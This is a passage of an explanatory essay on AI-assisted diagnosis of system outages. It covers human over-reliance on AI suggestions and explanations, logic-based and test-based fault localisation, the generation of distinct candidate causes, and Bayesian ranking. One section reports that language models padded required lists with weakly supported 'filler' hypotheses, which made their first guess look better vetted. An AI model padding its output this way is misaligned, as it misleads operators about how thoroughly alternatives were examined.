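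In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed these experiments and proposed a reason for their results. To explain a hypothesis, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. While they do this, they see the problem in terms of that hypothesis, judge the evidence by whether it fits, and search for more evidence of the same kind. As a result, they become more confident in the hypothesis and less confident in its rivals. Koehler argued that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will have this effect, even if they don't have to explain it.

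Probability theory makes the error easier to see. The evidence should change the odds between two causes according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the first cause is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the second cause is true)

Suppose the shop's error messages would appear with a probability of 90% if the database were full, and with the same probability if the network were broken. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the messages should not change the odds between the two explanations. But an engineer who assumes that the database is full, and asks whether the errors make sense, estimates only the first probability. Because it is high, the errors seem to the engineer to support the diagnosis.

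If Koehler is right, some ways of checking an AI's diagnosis will strengthen belief in it whether or not it is true. For example, going through the logs to see whether they fit the diagnosis would raise an engineer's confidence in it. Asking what the logs would look like if the network had failed instead would let the engineer compare how likely they are under each explanation.

Most of the work that Koehler reviewed concerned people who produced explanations themselves, whereas an operator reads someone else's. The effect seems to carry over to readers. Tešić and Hahn write that giving people an explanation of an event also consistently increases their confidence in it, and that simple explanations are among the more believable ones. This is a problem for diagnosis, because a simple account of an outage with several causes will be wrong. The direct evidence is weaker for the middle step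 of the sequence, where the reader reinterprets an ambiguous reading. Meyer and colleagues recorded what people asked and did, not what they made of each answer, and Pritchett does not report whether the pilots who crashed had looked at the engine speeds and felt reassured.

### Good and bad predictions on the same ward

The helicopter and heart attack experiments were designed around wrong suggestions, which makes suggestions look worse than they are. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice ranged from good to bad. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also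 saw an AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI notes marking the relevant data, both, or neither.

The participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were at their best, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were at their most misleading. The loss can exceed 100% because the score measures how much more concern participants showed for emergency patients than for the rest. Suppose a nurse working without AI rates her concern for emergency patients four points higher than for other patients. Doing 100% worse would erase that gap, and doing 120% worse would mean rating her concern for the other patients 0.8 points higher.

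Morey and colleagues note that the AI had trouble with some cases that nurses found easy on their own. Nurses who saw a misleading prediction got these cases wrong too, even with the marked data. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the notes sometimes accompanied a prediction they did not support, and participants still followed the prediction, which was shown as a solid red bar. Without predictions, the notes had a similar but weaker effect.

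The AI in this experiment estimated a risk and did not name a cause, so it was not strictly diagnosing, and nearly all the participants were students. But the experiment measured both how much the AI helped people when it was right and how much it hurt their performance when it was wrong. A team that tests a diagnostic tool mainly on cases the AI gets right will see a large benefit and may never notice the sharp drop in performance on the others.

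### Considering alternatives and still following the computer

An experiment with 30 airline pilots in the early 1990s suggests that a suggestion can steer people even if they think of an alternative themselves, although the pilots were planning routes, not diagnosing faults. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, gave the pilots four flights with bad weather ahead and one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots to each version. In the first version, the pilots sketched new routes on a map and the program worked out details such as fuel. The second could also find a route on request, within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The third suggested a route as soon as the flight began, and the pilots could then explore others with the same tools.

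On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested a risky eastern route between two severe thunderstorms because it treated the weather forecast as certain. Storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have merged. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose this one, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically. With groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance.

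Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion examined other kinds of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. But several of them treated the computer's suggestion as the default, which only a faultless alternative could replace. They worked out a western route and rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then went back to the suggested route without asking what would happen if the storms moved. One of them said afterwards that he would really have preferred the western route.

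The first flight suggests a possible cause of this unequal treatment. Pilots who had to sketch a route north of a storm zoomed in to choose each point along it. At one of these points they could see how close the direct line ran to the storm, and some began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Six of the ten sketchers chose a wider detour. Most of the pilots who didn't sketch looked at the computer's finished route on a map of the whole country, where it looked fine. Smith and colleagues therefore consider "over-reliance" a shallow label, because these pilots had missed a doubt that drawing the route would have raised, rather than simply handing the decision to the computer.

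The suggestions also helped. On the second flight, all ten pilots with automatic suggestions took the efficient northern route. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes took a southern route that used about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes. Three of the pilots who sketched had not looked at the wind map.

### Suggestion, argument and prose

A language model's diagnosis usually gives a suspected cause (the database is full) and an argument for it (orders have been heavy since noon), both in fluent prose. Any of the three could sway a reader, and the remedy depends on which one does. If it is the argument or the prose, a tool could give only the suspected cause. That would help little if the suspected cause alone is enough to sway the reader.

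The experiments described so far show that the name of a diagnosis can be enough to steer people. The patient in Basel passed on two or three words from his family doctor, with no reasons, and the students' accuracy fell from 92% to 27%. The nurses followed a percentage and a red bar, again without any fluent text.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), participants saw the same model answers to questions either with or without an explanation. When the model's answer was correct and came without sources, participants' final answers agreed with it 67.2% of the time without an explanation and 78.2% of the time with one. Their confidence rose from 4.55 to 5.26 on a seven-point scale. Explanations also increased agreement when the model was wrong. Participants who read an explanation were less likely to ask a follow-up question, which for an operator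 would mean ending the investigation sooner.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that their participants could not easily check. High school graduates judged an AI's answers to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each judged eight answers, of which four were wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups. Those who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the correct ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also read an argument that the answer was right accepted 75% and about 58%. (The figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy rates in the paper.)

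The paper's results don't support its conclusion that explanations of this kind increase false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was 47.3% among people who saw no explanation and 43.9% among those who read the one-sided argument. The argument made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, but the increase was larger for correct answers, and the small increase for wrong ones could be due to chance. Reading the argument may have helped people a little.

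The effect of an explanation's style is harder to isolate, but Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) came close in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to judge from a table of facts whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everybody saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group got no explanation, and the others read one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The predictions were the same in every version, and the explanations were of similar length and difficulty.

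The explanations led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, however persuasive the text. In an unplanned analysis, the more persuasive texts seemed to slow people down and make them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. The model wrote each version from scratch, and the extreme one contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the texts differed in more than polish.

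Length has a clearer effect on confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more confident in a model's answers when the explanations were longer, even if the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Longer explanations can also contain more reasons, which may account for part of this effect. Pritchett's results with pilots give a reason to doubt that more text is more useful. More pilots called the screen helpful as it became more detailed, but only up to the third of its six levels. At the highest level, which included recovery instructions, more of them said that it slowed their decisions.

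These experiments used different tasks and measures, so their effects can't be ranked precisely. But there is much stronger evidence that a wrong suggestion does harm without any explanation than that good prose adds to the harm. Cutting an AI's diagnosis to one line would probably not protect the operator, and it would remove reasoning in which the operator might have found a mistake.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

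Over-reliance means following an AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that is equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Suppose an AI makes 100 diagnoses, 80 of them correct, and its explanations raise acceptance of both correct and wrong diagnoses by ten percentage points. Operators then accept eight more correct diagnoses and two more wrong ones. They make more correct decisions, but whether the result is better overall depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does, and shutting down the only working engine does far more harm than a short delay.

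An explanation can do better than this exchange only if it looks different when the AI is wrong, and sometimes it does. Palod and colleagues report that in the study by Kim and colleagues, inconsistencies in the model's text and links to sources each made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers. The fact-checkers in Warren's experiment turned to the evidence when an explanation seemed flawed. This protection depends on the model's mistakes being visible, and a model that writes better may leave fewer visible flaws in a wrong diagnosis.

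A designer can also make the explanation's wording reflect the model's confidence. When Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues adjusted explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling which answers were correct. This requires the model's confidence to correspond to its accuracy, since a model with high confidence in a wrong diagnosis will produce a confident explanation of it.

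In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the explanation according to how much the reader trusted the AI. Their participants were lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from a list of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's recommendation and stated confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

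The researchers then had the system give reasons against its own recommendation to people whose trust was high, and reasons for it to people whose trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance, both too much and too little, by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause also reduced over-reliance. The system had to ask people to rate their trust after every problem, because the researchers could not reliably infer it from behaviour. An engineer in the middle of an outage is unlikely to give a rating, and may use the tool too rarely to develop a stable level of trust.

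*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found no significant difference in people's reported trust between a language model that only produced plans and one that also explained them. The researchers suggest that people cared mainly about whether the plans were correct. That may be true where people can see for themselves whether a plan works, but it would fit the pilots and doctors less well, because they had to act before they knew. People can also report equal trust in two systems while following one of them more often.

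### Engineers during an outage

None of these experiments involved repairing a broken online service, so their numbers don't transfer directly to engineers on call. An engineer can often check a diagnosis within seconds, and mistakenly restarting a healthy database is easier to recover from than crashing a helicopter. Several engineers may also work on the same outage, and one may doubt a diagnosis that another believes. But engineers work under time pressure, and when a tool has been right for weeks, they have the same good reason for trust that the helicopter pilots had. Palcuie's remark that new colleagues at Anthropic immediately believe the capacity explanation is anecdotal evidence that engineers may also accept a single explanation too readily.

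The engineers' own impressions would not be enough to answer this question. Morey and colleagues cite a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Google's controlled comparison of its Incident Hypothesis tool is better evidence, but an average over all incidents would hide cases where the tool pointed to the wrong cause.

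Researchers could test this directly by giving engineers recordings of real outages with a correct diagnosis, a wrong one or none. Some diagnoses would only name the suspected cause, some would add an argument, and some would give the same argument in longer or more polished prose. The researchers could then record which graph each engineer opened first, how long they took to run a test that could prove the diagnosis wrong, and what they finally changed.

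## Producing candidate causes that really differ

A list of candidate causes helps an operator only if it includes the true cause and the other entries are real alternatives. Engineers generated such lists long before language models existed. One method starts from a description of how the system should behave, and another starts from a record of which parts ran when it failed. Language models draw on text about other failures, and understanding the older methods makes it easier to see how the models' lists go wrong.

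### Deriving the candidates by logic

Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) defined diagnosis for any system whose correct behaviour an engineer can write down in logic. The method needs no records of earlier failures, only a list of the system's parts, a description of what each part does when it works, and an observation that contradicts the description.

The first step is to find the *conflicts*, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working, given the observations. In the online shop, the log entry about the unreachable database gives the conflict {database, network, password}, because the program would have reached the database if all three had been working. A diagnosis has to include at least one part from every conflict. Otherwise it would imply that all the parts in some conflict were working, which contradicts the observations.

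A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The set of all parts is always a hitting set for a system's conflicts, but a diagnosis that blames every part is useless, so Reiter also required a diagnosis to be minimal, meaning that it includes no superfluous parts. He proved that the diagnoses of a system are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its conflicts. There may be several, and the logic gives no basis for choosing one over the others.

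The standard example is a small circuit that de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, used to explain their diagnostic program. It has three multipliers and two adders:

| Part | What it computes | Correct result | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3 × 2 | 6 | not measured |
| M2 | 2 × 3 | 6 | not measured |
| M3 | 2 × 3 | 6 | not measured |
| A1 | M1 + M2 | 12 | 10 |
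| A2 | M2 + M3 | 12 | 12 |

If A1, M1 and M2 were all working, A1 would give 12. It gives 10, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict, and so far any one of the three could be the only broken part.

The second conflict is less obvious because it comes from the result that looks right. Suppose that A1, M1, M3 and A2 are all working. M1 gives 6 and A1 gives 10, so M2 must give 4. M3 gives 6, so A2 should give 4 + 6 = 10. But A2 gives 12, so {A1, M1, M3, A2} is a conflict too.

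A1 and M1 each belong to both conflicts, so either could be the only fault. M2 belongs only to the first and needs a partner from the second. That leaves four minimal diagnoses:

- {A1}: A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10.
- {M1}: M1 gives 4 instead of 6.
- {M2, M3}: M2 gives 4 and M3 gives 8, so the second sum happens to be right.
- {M2, A2}: M2 gives 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12.

An engineer who looked only at the wrong number would have kept M2 as a possible sole cause. The correct number rules that out, which is a reason to give a diagnostic tool the healthy readings as well as the alarms.

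Five parts give 32 combinations of working and broken parts, and 27 of them fit the measurements, because adding broken parts to a diagnosis never contradicts anything. Each of the 27 contains at least one of the four minimal diagnoses, so those four are enough to represent them all. The list is therefore short, has no duplicates, and omits nothing that the description allows, which no method based on a language model can guarantee.

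The guarantee depends on the description being correct. If a damaged wire delivers the wrong number to A1 and nobody has listed the wire as a part, the method will identify A1 or M1 as the fault, never the wire. De Kleer and Williams also assumed that parts don't change their behaviour over time, which excludes intermittent faults. Online services break both assumptions, since nobody has a complete description of such a service and engineers keep changing it. Size is also an obstacle. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) notes that the number of combinations to search can double with every added part. For a service with 60 components, like the demonstration shop in the study by Riddell and colleagues, such doubling gives more than a billion billion combinations. Good algorithms avoid checking most of them, but somebody still has to write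 the description.

### Scoring lines of code by their tests

Programmers often have something cheaper than a full description of correct behaviour, namely a set of tests, some of which fail. Spectrum-based fault localisation records which lines each test runs and gives a high score to lines that run mostly in failing tests. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007), in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, compared formulas for the score and got the best results with one from molecular biology, called Ochiai:

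score of a line = f ÷ √(F × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing tests that run the line, p is the number of passing tests that run it, and F is the total number of failing tests. The score is 1 if every failing test runs the line and no passing test does, and 0 if no failing test runs it.

Suppose the shop wants to take 20% off orders of ten or more items, and its program contains these four lines:

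```
1  total = price * quantity
2  if quantity >= 10:
3      total = total * 0.9
4  print(total)
```

Tests with 1 and 5 items pass. Tests with 10 and 20 items fail, because line 3 takes off only 10%.

| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 ÷ √(2 × 4) = 0.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 ÷ √(2 × 2) = 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |

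Line 3, the faulty line, ranks first. Suppose instead that the shop had wanted a 10% discount starting at 100 items. The mistake would then be in line 2, but the same two tests would fail and run the same lines, so every score would stay the same. The formula counts a test as failed but does not use the wrong price it returned, which would distinguish the two cases.

A faulty line can also run without making a test fail. Abreu and colleagues describe a function that sorts fractions but swaps only their numerators. For one input, later swaps undo the damage and the test passes. The faulty block still ranks first, but its score is 0.58, against 0.50 for the next block. On 120 faulty versions of seven small programs, a programmer working down the ranked list would have had to inspect about 20% of the code on average.

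Real bugs are harder to locate. Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, ran Ochiai and four other formulas on 310 bugs from Python projects. For 16% of the bugs, Ochiai's top-ranked line was one that the official repair changed. Such a line was in the top five for 41% of the bugs and in the top ten for 51%. For 72% of the bugs, only one test failed, so every line that runs in that test and in no passing test gets the same perfect score.

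If the same tests run two lines of code, the tests can't distinguish them, so ranking one above the other is arbitrary. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) found that the number of lines tied with the faulty one was the best predictor of whether the scores could locate the fault.

Smytzek and Zeller tried to break the ties with richer evidence, such as variable values and the outcomes of conditions, but it hardly helped. Averaged over the five formulas, the share of bugs for which a repaired line ranked first rose from 15.3% to 16.1%, while replacing the learned weights with random ones gave 17.3%. A single failing run differs from the passing runs in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with the place that needs repair.

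More detail about one failure helped little until a ranking program had learned from other failures which details matter. To rank the lines in one project, the researchers trained the program on the bugs of all the other projects. It put a repaired line first for 29.0% of the bugs and among the first ten for 67.9%.

### Several causes in one answer

A language model is trained on accounts of many failures, so it can suggest causes that aren't in any system description and that no test has triggered. The simplest way to get several causes from it is to ask for them in one answer. The model then writes the second cause with the first in its context, which can stop it from repeating itself but can also make the second cause a variation on the first.

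The usual score for such lists is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the true cause is among the first k entries. It can only go up as the list gets longer, even if the added entries are worthless. Riddell and colleagues, who required three hypotheses for every simulated outage, also calculated what random guessing would have achieved. These are the figures for naming the right component, for the model with the best overall results (the larger Qwen 3) in its best way of working on each service:

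| Service | First entry: model | First entry: guessing | Three entries: model | Three entries: guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS | 36% | 10% | 52% | 30% |
| Online Boutique | 10% | 2% | 24% | 5% |

The rise from 36% to 52% on MicroSS is weak evidence for reporting a list, because the model's second and third entries were barely better than random guesses. The first entry was wrong in 64% of cases, and the next two caught the right component in only a quarter of those (16 of 64). A guessing rate of 10% implies about ten possible locations, so ruling out the first answer and picking two of the remaining nine at random would have been right 22% of the time.

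The second and third entries helped much more on Online Boutique. The first entry missed 90 of every 100 cases, and the next two caught 14 of those 90, or about 16%. Random picks would have caught less than 4%. A list's score means little without the chance baseline, especially when there are few possible answers.

MicroSS has five kinds of fault, so three different random guesses would include the right kind 60% of the time. In its one-pass runs, the same model included the right kind among its three hypotheses only 51% of the time, although its first hypothesis had the right kind in 42% of cases, about twice the 20% expected from one guess. One likely reason is that its hypotheses often named different components with the same kind of fault, so three hypotheses may have covered only one or two kinds.

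Riddell and colleagues saw the cause of this in the transcripts. When a model was confident in only one or two hypotheses, it would "reach" for the rest because the task required three. The effect also appeared in their statistics. Answers that contained a hypothesis with insufficient evidence were more likely than others to contain a correct one, apparently because the weak hypothesis was padding added to a good first guess.

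Filler explanations waste the operator's time during an outage and may make the first explanation look better than it is. An engineer who sees "database full" above two obviously silly alternatives might conclude that the system looked for other causes and found no plausible ones.

The obvious remedy is to let the number of candidate causes vary. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses technical problems in conversation with a user. The length of its list depends on how many distinct mechanisms the model finds plausible. The list also includes an "other cause" entry for anything missing, which lets the model express its remaining doubt without inventing a cause. The agent may not choose this entry as its final diagnosis. The approach still depends on the model's own judgement of which mechanisms are distinct.

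### Repeated samples and separate investigators

A second way to get a list is to ask for one cause many times, each time in a new session. The answers vary because a language model generates them partly at random, and the separate sessions prevent one answer from influencing the next. A program or another model then groups the answers that mean the same thing. Riddell and colleagues recommend a related technique called self-consistency, which keeps only the most common answer, but they did not test it. For a candidate list, the rarer answers that self-consistency discards are of more interest.

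Repeated samples all come from the same model and share its gaps, so their agreement shows that the model is consistent but not that it is right. Claude misread Palcuie's graphs of a lost cache in the same way every time, so more samples would only have added votes for the wrong cause.

Different answers also don't always represent different theories of a failure. When Smytzek and Zeller retrained their evidence-weighing program on the same bug from a different random starting point, the new version typically shared only about 4% of its twenty most important clues with the old one. The data supported too many answers equally well, so the result depended on chance. A language model that gives five different causes in five sessions may be doing something similar, so somebody still has to check each cause against the evidence.

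A third way is to give the sessions different jobs. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for faults in the software of self-driving heavy vehicles. Up to five language-model analysts work at the same time in separate sessions, each starting from the same neutral record of the incident:

- One reconstructs the timeline and works out which events depended on which.
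- One looks for alternative explanations with methods from engineering, such as asking "why?" five times in a row.
- One traces the behaviour through the code.
- One looks for a recent change that could have introduced the fault, and reports nothing unless it finds evidence of one.
- One evaluates the cause that the person who reported the fault suspected, and runs only if the report named one.

In this design, the analyst who looks at recent changes may report finding nothing, which removes the pressure to produce filler. A separate analyst examines the reporter's suspicion. A neutral record should keep that suspicion from steering the other analysts the way the family doctor's diagnosis steered the students in Basel, provided that whoever writes the record leaves the suspicion out.

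Working separately keeps the analysts from influencing one another's theories, but they can still make the same mistakes. If all five run on the same language model, they may all misinterpret the same measurement. If the record omits an alarm, all five start without that information.

Some evidence from industry suggests that dividing the work among several agents helps. Resolve AI sells agents that investigate outages, and its chief architect, Karis, has described three generations of them. The first, in early 2024, followed a fixed script that gathered evidence and ranked hypotheses. It handled common failures, but its reports on rare ones looked complete while missing the cause, which was outside what the script examined. The second was a single agent that decided where to look. The third has several investigators that pursue different hypotheses in parallel, each given only the evidence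 for its own, and a separate verifier that checks whether the evidence supports their conclusions.

Karis reports that the third generation identified the root cause more than twice as often as the second on the company's own set of realistic incidents. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and it measures the accuracy of the final diagnosis, not the quality of the list of candidates. Karis credits most of the gain to the verifier. The result therefore supports having someone who isn't committed to a theory check it, but is weaker evidence on whether separate investigators think of better candidates.

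### Testing whether two candidates differ

However a system produces its candidates, it can compare them before it reports them. Two entries may differ in mechanism (what went wrong), in prediction (what an engineer would see if they looked) and in repair (what to do about it). The online shop offers examples of several combinations:

| Two candidates | Different mechanism? | Different prediction? | Different repair? |
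|---|---|---|---|
| The database has reached its connection limit / The database has no free connections left | No | No | No |
| A cable between the servers is broken / A network switch between them has failed | Yes | Not for a ping | Yes |
| The new release never closes its connections / The new release opens too many at once | Yes | Yes | Not at first |
| The database is refusing connections / The shop's program has an old password | Yes | Yes | Yes |

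The first pair is one candidate worded two ways, so a list that contains both gives that candidate twice the space it should have. If the system adds a probability to each entry, it may also count the same possibility twice.

A failed ping fits both a broken cable and a broken switch. Until an observation separates these two faults, the AI can report them as one entry, such as "the network between the servers has failed", with a note that the repair depends on which part is broken. In the circuit, a finer observation can split such a group. M1's output would measure 4 if M1 is the broken part and 6 under the other three diagnoses. M3's output would measure 8 for {M2, M3} and 6 for {M2, A2}.

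The operator can roll back the faulty release before knowing the mechanism, because doing so stops the errors in either case. The mechanism matters the next morning, when a programmer has to fix the code. How finely a list should divide the possible causes therefore depends on who reads it and when.

Prediction is probably the most useful of the three comparisons for an automatic check, because it is the hardest to satisfy by describing one mechanism in two different ways. If the system can't name a measurement that would come out differently for two entries, it can merge them.

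Some entries differ in mechanism, prediction and repair but still aren't rivals, because one caused the other. In Microsoft's example from the first section, an overloaded database and a slow query differ in all three ways, but the query caused the overload, so they belong in one entry.

### Causes that act together

Explaining a failure can also require two independent faults. In the circuit, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2} are each a single explanation made of two faults. De Kleer and Williams point out that earlier diagnostic programs of this kind assumed a single fault, which amounts to keeping only the parts that belong to every conflict. Here those parts are A1 and M1, so an engineer whose M2 and M3 were both broken would replace two healthy parts.

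A program that prints the largest of three numbers shows why joint causes are so easy to miss. Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations*, use a version with three conditions, one for each number, all of them wrong. Running it with one condition repaired at a time gives these results:

| Input | Correct output | Original program | Only first condition repaired | Only second repaired | Only third repaired |
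|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | nothing | nothing | nothing | 3 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 | 61 | 1 | nothing |
| −1, 3, 1 | 3 | nothing | nothing | 3 | nothing |

A programmer who has only the test with 6, 2 and 1 might repair the first condition, see the test fail, undo the repair and try the next. The test fails all three times, so they rule out all three conditions, although the first and third are both at fault. Testing candidates one at a time works well when they are rival explanations, but it rejects the true explanation when it has two parts.

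Orvalho and colleagues apply Reiter's method to such programs, treating the statements as the parts and the failing tests, with their correct outputs, as the observations. A diagnosis is a minimal set of statements such that the program could pass every failing test if those statements were switched off or could take any value. Their tool, CFaults, analyzes all the failing tests at once and finds the three conditions.

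Two older methods treat each failing test separately and then combine the results, and neither works well on this program. BugAssist chooses the diagnosis that appears for the most tests. Here it selects the statement that reads the input and the last print statement, and misses all three faulty conditions. Blaming the input statement can explain almost any failure, because a program that can replace its own input can produce almost any answer. Counting votes favours explanations vague enough to fit everything, and the same could happen when a system samples a language model many times and keeps the most frequent cause. CFaults counters this by penalising diagnoses that blame input and output statements, so minimality alone was not enough to identify the sensible diagnosis.

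The other method, SNIPER, combines the diagnoses for the different tests in every possible way. Its results include the right answer and 1,296 other diagnoses. On some student programs, it listed up to 100,000 diagnoses where CFaults listed fewer than ten. A list that long isn't useful, even though it contains the true cause.

CFaults found a valid diagnosis for 480 of 682 faulty student programs, compared with 265 for BugAssist, though Orvalho and colleagues had to rebuild the older tools for the comparison. CFaults timed out on 188 programs, with a limit of one hour each. The programs were exercises from an introductory course, so the method is far from handling a large online service.

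For language models, the question is largely open. Every simulated outage in the study by Riddell and colleagues had exactly one fault, so a model could never gain by proposing two that acted together. Requesting "the three most likely causes" has a similar effect, because it encourages the model to list each fault separately. If the shop's new release slowly leaks connections and somebody has also lowered the database's connection limit, the model should list both in one entry and state that neither alone would have stopped the checkout.

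## Ranking the candidates and choosing the test that separates them

Even when a list contains the true cause, the operator still has to decide which entry to believe and what to check next. Probability theory helps with both decisions. Suppose the online shop installs a new version of its program, and a few minutes later some customers start getting errors at the checkout. The shop updates its servers gradually, so the old and new versions both serve customers for a while.

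The engineer on duty can think of three causes: the release may contain a bug, the database may be failing, or the exchange rates may be stale. The shop fetches the rates from another program (an *upstream* service), and the checkout refuses to use rates that are too old. Because the errors began right after the release, the engineer gives a bug in the release a probability of 50%, the stale rates 20% and the database 15%. The remaining 15% is for a cause that nobody has listed.

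### Updating the list

The engineer compares the two versions and finds that they fail equally often. How this result changes the list depends on how probable it was under each candidate.

If the release had a bug, the old version should still work, so the engineer gives equal failure rates only a 5% chance. The chance isn't zero because a new version can damage something that both versions share. For example, a release that opens database connections and never closes them would soon leave the old version without connections too. Stale rates or a failing database should affect both versions alike, so the engineer gives equal failure rates a 90% chance under either explanation. For the unlisted cause, the engineer has no theory to predict from and guesses 60%, because most faults would affect both versions.

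Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the result, and dividing by the total, gives the new list:

| Cause | Before | Probability of equal failure rates | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The release | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| Stale exchange rates | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.42 |
| The database | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 | 0.31 |
| Not listed | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.21 |
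| Total | 1.00 | | 0.430 | 1.00 |

The release drops from the top of the list to the bottom. This doesn't depend much on the engineer's first guess. An engineer who had given the release 80%, and divided the rest in the same proportions, would now give it 20%. The stale rates and the database keep their ratio of four to three, because the result was equally likely under either explanation.

### Weight of evidence

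It is useful to have a number for how strongly one result counts for or against one cause. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a decision aid on such a number, the *weight of evidence*. It is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the result if the cause is true ÷ probability of the result if the cause is false)

A positive weight supports the cause, a negative one counts against it, and zero does neither. For the release, the numerator is 0.05. The denominator is the average over the other three rows, weighted by their starting probabilities: (0.180 + 0.135 + 0.090) ÷ 0.50 = 0.81. The ratio is 0.062, and its base-2 logarithm, the weight, is about −4. Each unit doubles or halves the odds, so a weight of −4 takes the release from even odds to about 1 to 16, which is the 6% in the table. The same result has a weight of +1.5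 for the stale rates and +1.4 for the database.

Because these weights are logarithms, the engineer can add them up across several results, but only if the results are independent given the cause. Le and colleagues make the same assumption in their software. Two graphs drawn from the same error log are one piece of evidence, and listing both counts it twice, which is easy to do in a report with a column headed "evidence for".

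Such a column can also correctly list one finding under two causes. The equal failure rates support both the stale-rates and database explanations relative to the list as a whole, but they don't help choose between the two at all.

### The cause nobody has listed

Le and colleagues define "the cause is false" to mean that one of the other listed causes is true. In their example, a doctor considers Covid, influenza and pneumonia, so "not Covid" means "influenza or pneumonia". If the shop's engineer used this definition and deleted the last row of the table, the probability that stale rates were the cause would rise from 42% to 53%. They would then look more likely than not, although the engineer had learned nothing new about them.

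Philosophers know this problem from the debate about *inference to the best explanation*, the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than any available rival. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen objected that the available hypotheses may all be false, in which case the method selects the best of a bad lot. Dellsén argues in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* that three attempts to dismiss this objection fail.

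Peter Lipton proposed comparing a hypothesis with its own negation, since one of the two has to be true. Dellsén replies with the example of someone who comes home to a broken lock and missing valuables. "Nobody broke in" explains none of this, so the burglary hypothesis wins automatically, as would any other hypothesis that explained anything at all. The shop's engineer had the same problem with "the release is not at fault". The engineer could calculate the probability of equal failure rates under that hypothesis, 0.81, only after listing specific alternatives and making a guess about the unlisted ones.

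Lipton also argued that people who can reliably pick the best hypothesis from a set would generally have thought of the true one. This is partly right, because the knowledge an engineer needs to rank causes also helps in listing them. But the Google engineers who suspected a missing database index knew enough to see that it couldn't explain the slow images, and they still hadn't thought of the access control bug.

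Jonah Schupbach's defence is that a form of inference only has to handle its material well, and that false hypotheses in its input don't count against it. Even if he is right, this doesn't help an operator, because the healthy database gets restarted whether the mistake was in the ranking or in the list of candidates.

The alternative is to change the rule. Dellsén mentions several ways to do this, such as also requiring the best explanation to meet a minimum standard, or concluding only that it is probable. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would allow the inference only to someone who already has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which puts it late in an investigation. On that view, an agent should use a list it draws up in the first minute of an outage to plan what to check, and should not yet conclude anything from it.

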